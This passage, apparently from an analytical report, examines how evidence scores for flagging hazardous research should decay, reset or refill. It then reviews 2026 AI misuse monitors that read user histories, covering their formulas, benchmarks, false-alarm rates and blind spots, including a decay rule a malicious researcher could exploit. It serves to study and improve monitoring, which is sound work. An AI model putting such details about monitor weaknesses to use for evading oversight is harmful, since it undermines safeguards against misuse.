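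A pathogen laboratory with a steady 3% signal rate would rarely trigger this alarm, even though nobody had set a baseline for it. A hazardous programme with a steady 4% rate from the first day would also rarely trigger it because, as Saha and Ramdas note, their method can't distinguish a change at the very start from no change at all. The alarm would, however, flag a plant biologist who openly moved into virology, since a legitimate change of subject is still a change. It is therefore better suited to finding files that need an explanation than to judging whether the work is hazardous.

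### How low should the floor be?

A floor at zero treats a researcher with twenty honest years as though they had just arrived. Shiryaev's Bayesian model gives a way to check whether that is reasonable. Suppose an honest researcher has a small chance *p* of turning hazardous at each proposal. Ignoring a tiny correction, the odds of a hazardous programme then follow

new odds = (old odds + *p*) × likelihood ratio.

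During a long run without signals, each proposal multiplies the odds by 0.970, but the added *p* keeps them from falling to zero, and they settle at about 32 times *p*.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 researchers turns hazardous at some point in a 4,000-proposal career. Then *p* is 1 in 40 million, and the odds settle at about 1 in 1.25 million, which is 4.8 below the starting odds of 1 in 10,000 on the log scale. A hazardous programme would need about 453 proposals to reach the alarm boundary from there.

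The odds would settle at the starting level instead only if about 1 in 1,600 honest researchers turned hazardous every year. Over twenty years that is 1.2% of them, more than 100 times the assumed base rate. A floor at zero is therefore very cautious if changes are rare. It can still be a sensible alarm rule, but a reviewer shouldn't convert the floored score into a harm probability, because the score leaves out evidence in the researcher's favour.

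### Letting old evidence fade

An institution could instead let all evidence fade gradually. With exponential decay, the score loses a fixed fraction of its value at each proposal before the new evidence goes in. For a half-life of 200 proposals, or one year's work, the rule is

new score = 0.99654 × old score + log likelihood ratio.

The score stops drifting once the amount it loses to decay at each step balances the average new evidence. An honest researcher's score therefore settles near the average evidence per step divided by the fraction lost per step, which is −0.0166 / 0.00346 = −4.8.

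| Record | Typical score after 4,000 proposals, no decay | Typical score with decay |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, 1% signals | −66.4 | −4.8 |
| Hazardous programme, 4% signals | +103.6 | +7.5 |
| Legitimate laboratory, 3% signals | +47.0 | +3.4 |

If the baseline is right, at most 1 in 1,000 honest researchers is above the boundary at any one time when scores decay. Decay takes money from the gambler when the score is positive and gives money back when it is negative, but the gambler's expected holding at any particular proposal is still at most $1. As with CUSUM, there is no cap on how many honest researchers eventually cross the boundary.

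The ceiling on the hazardous score is a bigger concern. With a half-life of 200 proposals, the ceiling is +7.5, barely above the alarm boundary of 6.91. With a half-life shorter than about 185, it would be below the boundary, and the test would catch even a full-time programme only when signals happened to cluster. Even with a half-life of 200, a programme that follows a long honest record takes about 881 proposals to bring its average score up to the boundary, although random variation will usually carry it over sooner.

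Decay also doesn't fix a wrong baseline. With decay, the 3% laboratory's score hovers around 3.4 instead of climbing indefinitely. But the score fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 2.9, so it is above the boundary about 12% of the time. An institution that checked once a year would expect to find the laboratory above the boundary two or three times in twenty years. A CUSUM chart that restarted after each alarm would flag it more often, roughly every 460 proposals. In both cases, the remedy is to correct the baseline.

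The exponentially weighted moving average, another standard chart, gives older evidence less weight. According to *Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Generalized Shiryaev--Roberts Detection Procedure* (2013), Shiryaev-Roberts outperforms both this chart and CUSUM when the change comes after many restarts.

A malicious researcher who knows the decay rule can exploit it. If the score decays with time and has a half-life of one year, a two-year break cuts it from 6 to 1.5 without any honest work. Decay by number of proposals at least requires the researcher to submit work that the screener can examine.

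Resetting the score to zero every January has a similar weakness. A full-time programme has about a 37% chance of triggering the alarm in its first year. With yearly resets, the chance within two years is about 60%, compared with roughly 80% if the evidence carries over.

### Forgetting past alarms

Decay can also apply to an institution's own history of alarms. In alpha-investing, an institution regains part of its false-alarm budget whenever it raises an alarm. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways such a budget can fail over a long period. In "piggybacking", a run of correct alarms builds up so much budget that a string of false ones can follow. In "alpha-death", the institution uses up its budget during a long period without alarms and can hardly raise one again.

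One proposed method limits the share of alarms that are false, giving older alarms less weight. With a decay factor of 0.99, an alarm from 100 tests ago counts 37% as much as a new one. In a simulation of 1,000 tests in which most effects were real, followed by 1,000 in which few were, the ordinary method produced a spike of false alarms soon after the switch. The decaying version greatly reduced that spike.

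Decay alone did not prevent alpha-death. Ramdas and colleagues therefore suggest that a monitor with too little budget should stop testing until its old alarms carry almost no weight, then reset everything and resume. In their simulation, the monitor reset when the weighted number of alarms fell below 0.1, which takes about 230 tests after a single alarm. They also mention resetting at fixed intervals, such as every calendar year.

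Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, object that a monitor that has stopped testing can't flag even an extreme case. They add that nobody has proved the error rate stays under control after the reset. Their version uses decay to keep the alarm threshold from becoming impossibly strict, however long ago the last alarm was, so the monitor never has to stop testing.

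This solves the practical problem by changing what the guarantee covers. The monitor now controls the share of false alarms among recent alarms, so a wrongful suspension from five years ago hardly counts. That may suit a company watching its servers, where an old false alarm no longer matters, but a researcher who lost a career to a false alarm would reasonably say that it still does.

### Budgets that refill

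A risk budget limits expected harm, so the arguments for resetting an evidence score don't carry over to it. At a 1 in 10,000 risk per proposal, a 5% budget lasts about 513 proposals. If the institution refills the budget every year, the total it permits over ten years is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A researcher who makes 200 proposals a year would have only a 2% chance of causing serious harm in any year, so the yearly limit would never stop them. Over ten years, their chance of causing at least one serious harm would be about 18%.

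There is a reasonable argument for refilling the risk budget when an institution is deciding only about the next experiment. An experiment that ended without an accident can no longer cause one, and the next experiment carries the same risk whether the researcher has done 5 or 500 before it. But if the institution has promised the public that a project will carry at most a 5% risk in total, it has to count every experiment from the start, because refilling the budget would break that promise.

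Researchers have studied the same problem in detail in differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. The method adds random noise to each answer so that including or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. The answer can therefore shift an observer's log odds that the person is in the data by at most ε. A log score similarly measures how far a record shifts a reviewer's log odds.

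Privacy losses add up, which specialists call composition. Ten answers with a loss of 1 each have a total loss of at most 10, enough to multiply the observer's odds by about 22,000. Many small losses usually cancel in part, so the total tends to be smaller than their sum. For 100 answers with a loss of 0.1 each, a standard theorem limits the total to about 6.3 instead of 10, if one accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the limit fails.

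The standard theorems assume that the analyst fixes the loss from each question in advance. In practice, analysts choose their next question after seeing the last answer, as researchers do with experiments. In 2016, Rogers, Roth and colleagues introduced two tools for this case in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*. A privacy filter stops the analysis before the loss exceeds a total fixed at the start. A privacy odometer shows an upper limit on the loss so far, without a fixed total, and this limit must be valid whenever the analyst looks.

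"Privacy Odometers and Filters: Pay-as-you-Go Composition" proves that a filter can do about as well as the standard composition theorems, but that any odometer must sometimes give a slightly looser limit. As with repeated significance tests, a number that people may read at any moment needs extra room for error. An institution with a fixed risk budget needs something like a filter, while reviewers who only want a running total need something like an odometer.

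Apple's use of differential privacy shows how frequent refills can undermine a limit on privacy loss. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues examined the operating system's code. Each piece of data that a computer sent to Apple had a privacy loss of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day across four uses, such as learning new words and popular emojis. Because Apple renewed this allowance every day, the permitted loss after 30 days was 480, far too high to guarantee meaningful privacy. The researchers urged Apple to set a limit for the lifetime of the device.

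A privacy budget shouldn't refill with time, because an observer doesn't lose information when the day ends. The same is true of some research risks. If a researcher has learned how to make a pathogen spread more easily, or has one of its components in a freezer, the start of a new year doesn't reduce the danger. The institution could reasonably give back part of the budget if someone verified that the researcher had destroyed the component, though the researcher would still have any knowledge gained.

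### What justifies forgetting?

The case for forgetting evidence about intent depends on whether people change. Criminologists have measured something similar. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), Blumstein and Nakamura studied people first arrested in New York State in 1980. They asked how long someone had to go without another arrest before their risk of one fell to that of the general population of the same age. For people arrested at 18, it took about 7.7 years after a robbery, 4.3 after an aggravated assault and 3.8 after a burglary.

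These results support giving old offences less weight, but they apply only loosely to research records. An arrest is much stronger evidence of wrongdoing than a screener's signal, and most of the signals in the running example come from people who have done nothing wrong. The figures also cover ordinary crimes, often by young people, whereas a hazardous research programme may require years of planning.

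The lower risk also applied to people who had gone years without another arrest, and that clean record was itself evidence, so time alone didn't produce the lower risk. A log score already includes credit for clean work, because it falls by 0.031 for every proposal without a signal. About 45 such proposals offset one signal. If the institution also lets the signal decay over the same period, it may credit the researcher twice for the same good behaviour.

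Whether an old signal should fade depends on what the institution suspects. If it suspects a programme that has run for ten years, a signal from the first year is as relevant as one from last week. If it suspects that someone took over the account in March, both the signals and the good record from before March are nearly irrelevant. CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts allow for every possible starting date, whereas decay discounts old signals at the same rate whatever the suspicion.

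An institution might also delete old signals because it thinks it unfair to make researchers answer for a minor warning forever, or because keeping the signals invades their privacy. Those can be good reasons even if the signals are still informative. The institution should then accept that it will detect some harmful programmes later than it otherwise would, and it should not claim that the old evidence has become worthless.

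### What a clearance is worth

When a reviewer finds nothing wrong in a researcher's file, it is better to treat that decision as one more piece of evidence than to reset the harm score. Institutions may be most tempted to reset the score at that point. Steiner and Woodall describe this as the usual practice for monitoring surgeons, where a signal leads to an investigation and the chart then restarts at zero.

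Suppose reviewers clear 95% of the legitimate researchers they examine and 20% of the hazardous ones. A clearance then changes the log score by

log(0.20 / 0.95) = −1.56.

That is slightly more than enough to cancel one signal. A researcher's score at the alarm boundary of 6.91 would drop to 5.35, and the harm probability would fall from 9.1% to about 2.1%. Two more signals in quick succession would trigger the alarm again.

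Resetting the score to zero would subtract 6.91 instead. That would be correct only if a clearance were 1,000 times as likely for a legitimate researcher as for a hazardous one, so reviewers could mistakenly clear no more than about 1 in 1,000 hazardous programmes. A reviewer who reads a file and talks to the researcher is unlikely to be that reliable. Inspecting the laboratory might justify a larger subtraction than that kind of review does, but the institution would have to estimate how often inspections miss something.

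Repeated clearances don't solve this problem, because a second reviewer who reads the same file will probably reach the same conclusion for the same reasons. The institution can keep the full score to estimate the probability of harm and run a separate CUSUM chart on the work done since the last review, so that it doesn't call the researcher in after every few signals. This chart can restart at zero because it is used only to decide when there is enough new evidence to justify another review.

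The explanation found in a review can be far more useful than the clearance itself. Suppose the 3% laboratory reaches the boundary after 590 proposals, and the reviewer confirms that it does legitimate pathogen work for which a 3% signal rate is normal. The institution should then correct the baseline and recalculate the score from the first proposal. If hazardous work multiplies the odds of a signal by the same factor in this field as in others, the score falls from 6.9 to about −28. Resetting the score to zero would instead hide the mistake for about three years, until the same alarm went off again.

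## How do AI monitors that read a user's history treat long legitimate records?

In 2026 several developers published AI monitors that add up evidence over a conversation or over many sessions by the same user. Most did well on short histories, and adding up the evidence sometimes reduced false alarms, but hardly anyone has tested these monitors on long legitimate records.

Four of these monitors combine evidence in different ways. Corll takes the highest risk score in a conversation and adds bonuses to it. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) runs a CUSUM chart on the risk of each turn. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares three ways for a language model to judge a series of sessions. Isak and Dressman keep an inventory of what each user has obtained.

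| Monitor | Harmful histories caught | False alarms | Length of benign histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corll: highest score plus bonuses | 534 of 588 (90.8%) | 121 of 10,066 (1.20%) | Nearly all 3 or more user turns |
| Yan and colleagues: CUSUM, three test sets | 89% to 92% | 6.6% to 8.0% | About 5 turns on the main set |
| Azarafrooz: separate verdict on each session | 26 of 26 | 3 of 14 ordinary, 9 of 14 confusing | About 17 sessions |
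| Azarafrooz: one verdict on the whole log | 23 of 26 | 0 of 14 ordinary, 7 of 14 confusing | About 17 sessions |
| Azarafrooz: one verdict on the most unusual messages | 25 of 26 | 0 of 14 ordinary, 3 of 14 confusing | About 17 sessions |
| Isak and Dressman: inventory | 126 of 168 (75%) | 6 of 168 (3.6%) | Not given |

The 17 sessions are an average calculated from rounded totals, and the counts for Isak and Dressman are calculated from their published percentages. No source in the table reports false alarms by length of history, so good figures on short conversations do not show how often a five-year record would be wrongly flagged.

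### Scores for a single conversation

Corll's software looks for fixed wordings in each user turn and gives the turn a score between 0 and 1. With the default settings, the score for the conversation is

highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns that match + 0.15 × (kinds of pattern − 1) + bonuses,

and the alarm goes off at 0.7. Suppose two of four turns match different kinds of pattern, with scores of 0.3 and 0.5. The total is 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.15 = 0.875, so the software blocks the request.

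All 121 false alarms came from 10,000 real conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Typical causes were role-play, creative writing and ordinary discussion of what AI can do. Corll attributes these errors to the wording patterns rather than the formula. That explanation is plausible for conversations of a few turns, but in a longer record the formula's upward drift would also cause errors.

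The formula also adds a bonus of 0.7 when four consecutive messages closely resemble each other, because Corll treats repeated attempts as a strong sign of an attack. That bonus alone is enough to reach the alarm threshold, so a careful researcher who submits a detailed protocol and then three lightly corrected versions could be blocked even if none of the messages matches a suspicious wording.

The 1.20% false alarm rate is per conversation, so false alarms add up for a regular user. Someone who has 200 conversations a year would average 2.4 false alarms if the errors fell evenly on everyone. In the test, where 5.5% of conversations were harmful, 81.5% of alarms were correct. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct. The detection rate would also be lower if it included two further sets of harmful conversations, of which the formula caught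 none.

SafeDream takes its risk score from the internal state of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, just before the model answers each turn. The software converts the score to log odds, subtracts a baseline and adds the result to the CUSUM total. If the total is fairly high but still under the alarm threshold, a small second model simulates eight harmful and eight benign continuations of the conversation, each three turns long. The alarm goes off early if the two groups end far enough apart.

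When Yan and colleagues removed the CUSUM step, which adds up the evidence, false alarms on the main test set rose from 7.9% to 13.8%, although the monitor also caught more attacks (93.8% instead of 88.7%). Simulating only harmful continuations raised false alarms to 25.6%. Almost any conversation could turn harmful if a malicious user took it over, so the monitor needs to compare harmful continuations with benign ones.

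GPT-4o wrote the benign conversations on the same topics as the harmful ones and with a similar number of turns, so a monitor can't succeed just by recognising a dangerous subject. However, the researchers replaced any benign conversation in which one of three safety classifiers flagged a turn. Legitimate work that looks hazardous includes such turns, so the test leaves out the cases that matter most for a virologist.

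The baseline could cause problems over a longer record. Yan and colleagues describe it as the average log odds in benign conversations, so an honest user's total has no tendency to fall, unlike the honest researcher's score in the running example. Because the total also can't drop below zero, it wanders upwards, and its typical height grows with the square root of the number of turns. After 500 turns it would be roughly ten times as high as after 5. An honest researcher whose turns score slightly above the average would do worse still, because the total would climb steadily.

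The lack of downward drift in a typical user's total would become a fault if a company carried the total over from one conversation to the next. It is not a fault in a monitor for single conversations, which starts afresh each time. Setting the baseline a little above the benign average would restore the drift but would slow detection.

### Three ways to read many sessions

Azarafrooz's benchmark, CSTM-Bench, is closer to the problem of scoring a whole record. It has two sets of 54 histories. Each set contains 26 harmful histories, 14 ordinary benign ones and 14 benign ones that look suspicious only when someone reads the sessions together. In one kind of these suspicious-looking histories, a long series of routine approvals ends with one more request for approval, and every request stays within the rules for the AI agent that receives it.

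When the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the whole log, it flagged none of the ordinary benign histories but half of the confusing benign ones. Reporting the two rates separately is useful because a combined rate of 25% would hide this difference. A pathogen laboratory's record probably resembles the confusing histories more closely, so the higher rate is more relevant.

More context reduced false alarms for legitimate users here. The model flagged nine of the 14 confusing histories when it judged each session separately, seven when it read the whole log, and three when it read only a selection of the most unusual messages. On the second set, which has harder attacks, the model detected 19 of 26 attacks using the selection, compared with 13 using the whole log and 14 using separate sessions. The false-alarm rates are the same for both sets because the benign histories are identical.

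These samples are very small. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would still have a 23% chance of flagging none of 14 histories. Azarafrooz warns that the margins of error are mostly wider than the differences between the methods and advises readers to treat every figure as directional. The histories are also synthetic, and the agents in them do jobs such as customer support, code review and financial advice rather than assisting with laboratory research.

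The harmful histories average about 24 sessions, compared with about 17 for the benign ones. The benchmark therefore doesn't separate the effects of length and harm, but its design allows some rough extrapolation.

The method that judges sessions separately flags a user if any session looks bad. It wrongly flagged 3 of 14 ordinary histories of about 17 sessions each, or roughly 1.4% of sessions. If sessions were independent, 76% of honest users would have at least one flagged session after 100 sessions. A monitor with a tolerable error rate on this benchmark could still flag most of its regular users within a year.

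The model can read the whole log only if it fits in the context window, which holds a million tokens. The average history, with about 22 messages, took up 5% of that window. At that rate the window would be full after about 430 messages, or just over two years of the running example. Azarafrooz expects an operator to drop the oldest messages at that point, which for an honest researcher may include the original project description and the explanation that satisfied a reviewer.

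The third method avoids this limit with a list of at most 50 entries. Software compares each message with examples of acceptable requests to the same agent, and adds a message to the list only if it is more unusual than about 90% of those examples. Each entry has a weight that reflects how unusual its message was. When the list overflows, the software merges two entries and adds their weights. It looks for entries with similar meanings and favors pairs that already have high weights. The language model then reads the surviving messages in order of weight.

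If an honest user's messages vary about as much as the examples, one in ten will get onto the list, so about 500 ordinary messages would fill its 50 entries. After 4,000 proposals, about 400 would have qualified. The model would receive 50 entries distilled from those 400, with no indication that 3,600 unremarkable proposals had been left out. It would in effect compare the most unusual proposals from a twenty-year career with those from a newcomer's first month.

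The benchmark hardly tests how monitors treat long legitimate records. The longest harmful history in the first set has 40 messages, so the limit of 50 never mattered there. Giving the language model the total number of proposals and the share that qualified might help with long records, since it would restore some of the evidence in the researcher's favour.

### What an inventory costs in false alarms

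Isak and Dressman tested their inventory, Magnet, on 336 scenarios. Magnet's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 84.0%. A monitor that judged each session on its own scored 61.0%, and one that passed the 20 most suspicious messages to a language model scored 81.8%.

F1 depends on how common harmful cases are in the test, so it is a poor guide to how many honest users a monitor would flag. Isak and Dressman don't report a false-alarm rate, but they call their test set balanced, and all their percentages fit an even split of 168 harmful and 168 harmless cases. That split would give the following counts.

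| Monitor | Caught, of 168 | False alarms, of 168 | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sessions | 75 | 3 | 25 |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 | 17 |
| Inventory | 126 | 6 | 21 |

The inventory's advantage is that it catches more harmful cases. An alarm from it is no stronger as evidence of harm than one from the single-session monitor. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of harm after an alarm from either monitor would be only about 0.2%. There were so few false alarms that the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

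The harmless cases came partly from WildChat and partly from failed attempts to carry out the attacks. Some of the false alarms may therefore have come from simulated users who tried to do harm but did not get far enough to count as harmful. This makes the false alarm rate harder to apply to honest researchers, as does the unknown length of the harmless histories.

Isak and Dressman varied length in another experiment by adding benign sessions to harmful histories. F1 stayed fairly steady for all three monitors. This helps in judging whether a long history hides an attack, but it doesn't show whether an honest history looks worse as it grows. An inventory is especially exposed to that problem because it can only grow. Their library of components includes instructions for chemical synthesis, which an honest chemist might request in the first week.

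### When length gives the answer away

A badly designed test set can teach a monitor that long records are dangerous. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found this flaw in CoSafe, a set of 1,800 sessions. Every harmful session in it has three user turns and every benign one has a single turn, so software that only counted turns would separate the two groups perfectly. A monitor trained on such data could wrongly flag people with long careers because of the length of their records.

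Their own benchmark gives every session eight user turns and pairs harmful sessions with benign ones on similar topics. The monitor looks for what they call conversational risk accumulation. It tracks how far a conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the conversation has gathered, and whether the AI model has become more willing to comply.

They also tested the trained monitor on 972 sessions with human-written prompts, 750 of them harmful and 222 benign. The monitor scored a randomly chosen harmful session above a randomly chosen benign one about 92% of the time, which is a good result for a monitor trained only on synthetic sessions. But every session had three user turns, so the test can't show what happens as sessions get longer.

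The signals would need rethinking for a research career. Moving away from the opening subject may be suspicious within eight turns, but scientists normally change topics over ten years. The signal for sensitive information could also score a legitimate biography higher than an attempt to profile someone. Mishra and colleagues report that benign sessions about historical figures such as Marie Curie could score higher than harmful sessions about invented people, because the software recognised the real names more readily.

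### Flags that come before the harm

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts a flag anywhere in a benign transcript as a false alarm. This is the right rule for a researcher's record, because one mistaken suspension matters even if the monitor was correct about the researcher's other 3,999 proposals.

One benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work compares monitors at settings that flag at most 10% of the benign ones. That limit is far too high for a series of transcripts from the same person. At a 10% false alarm rate, if errors were independent, 88% of honest users would have at least one flagged transcript after 20.

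On harmful transcripts, the first flag counts as timely only if it falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the step that completes the harmful goal. Where the harm was spread over several requests, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored the harmful transcript higher in about 95% of random pairs of one harmful and one benign transcript. But all 17 monitor configurations did poorly at timing the first flag.

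A monitor can flag a researcher too late or too early, but early flags bear more directly on false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags a researcher at proposal 100, and the researcher begins a hazardous programme at proposal 300. A conventional test counts this as a success, but the first 100 proposals could just as well have belonged to an honest colleague, for whom the same flag would be a false alarm. Detection rates that ignore timing can therefore include lucky guesses, and a long record gives more chances for them. Pramod and colleagues offer a way to count such flags separately, and tests on research records should use it.

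### The test nobody in the table has run

Public chat logs are a poor stand-in for dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results could also help someone do harm. WildChat users ask about many subjects, while a toxicologist returns to the same alarming one for years. Corll also kept only WildChat conversations in which every turn was labeled non-toxic. Scientists may not always get more false alarms as a result, because Corll's patterns match wording common in role-play, which scientists might rarely use. But a monitor that responds to the subject of a request would probably flag scientists much more often than the general public.

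A better test would start with long legitimate records from fields whose normal work looks hazardous, such as pathogen biology, toxicology and pesticide chemistry, with records from plant biology or materials science for comparison. The testers would fix the threshold in advance, run the monitor through each record in order, and note the first alarm. They would plot the share of researchers flagged at least once within the first 50, 200, 1,000 and 4,000 proposals, with a separate curve for each field. They would also report how many planted hazardous programmes the monitor caught at the same threshold, and how soon.

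The shape of the curve would show how a monitor accumulates evidence, even if its developer kept the formula secret. With correct baselines, the curve would soon flatten for a likelihood ratio with no floor and keep rising slowly for a CUSUM chart. For an inventory of common components, it would climb towards 100%. If the curve rose for pathogen laboratories but stayed flat for plant biology, the likely cause would be a wrong baseline.

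The test would need many records. If a monitor flagged none of 300 honest researchers over 1,000 proposals each, the testers could be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than about 1% of such researchers. That would require 300,000 proposals, and showing a rate below 0.1% would require ten times as many.

In a company's own logs, a user's record stops growing once the company blocks them, so the longest records come from people the monitor never stopped. A false-alarm rate calculated from those records alone would be much too low. Testers would need to include everyone who was blocked or left, or else use records from before the monitor existed.

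Nobody has a five-year ChatGPT history yet, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Older archives of laboratory protocols and DNA orders could serve as long records instead, if institutions found a way to share them without exposing confidential work. Joining short chats from different people would produce an unrealistic record, because hazardous-looking work clusters in particular laboratories. Joining many conversations by the same user would be an easy first check of whether a monitor's score rises with length alone.
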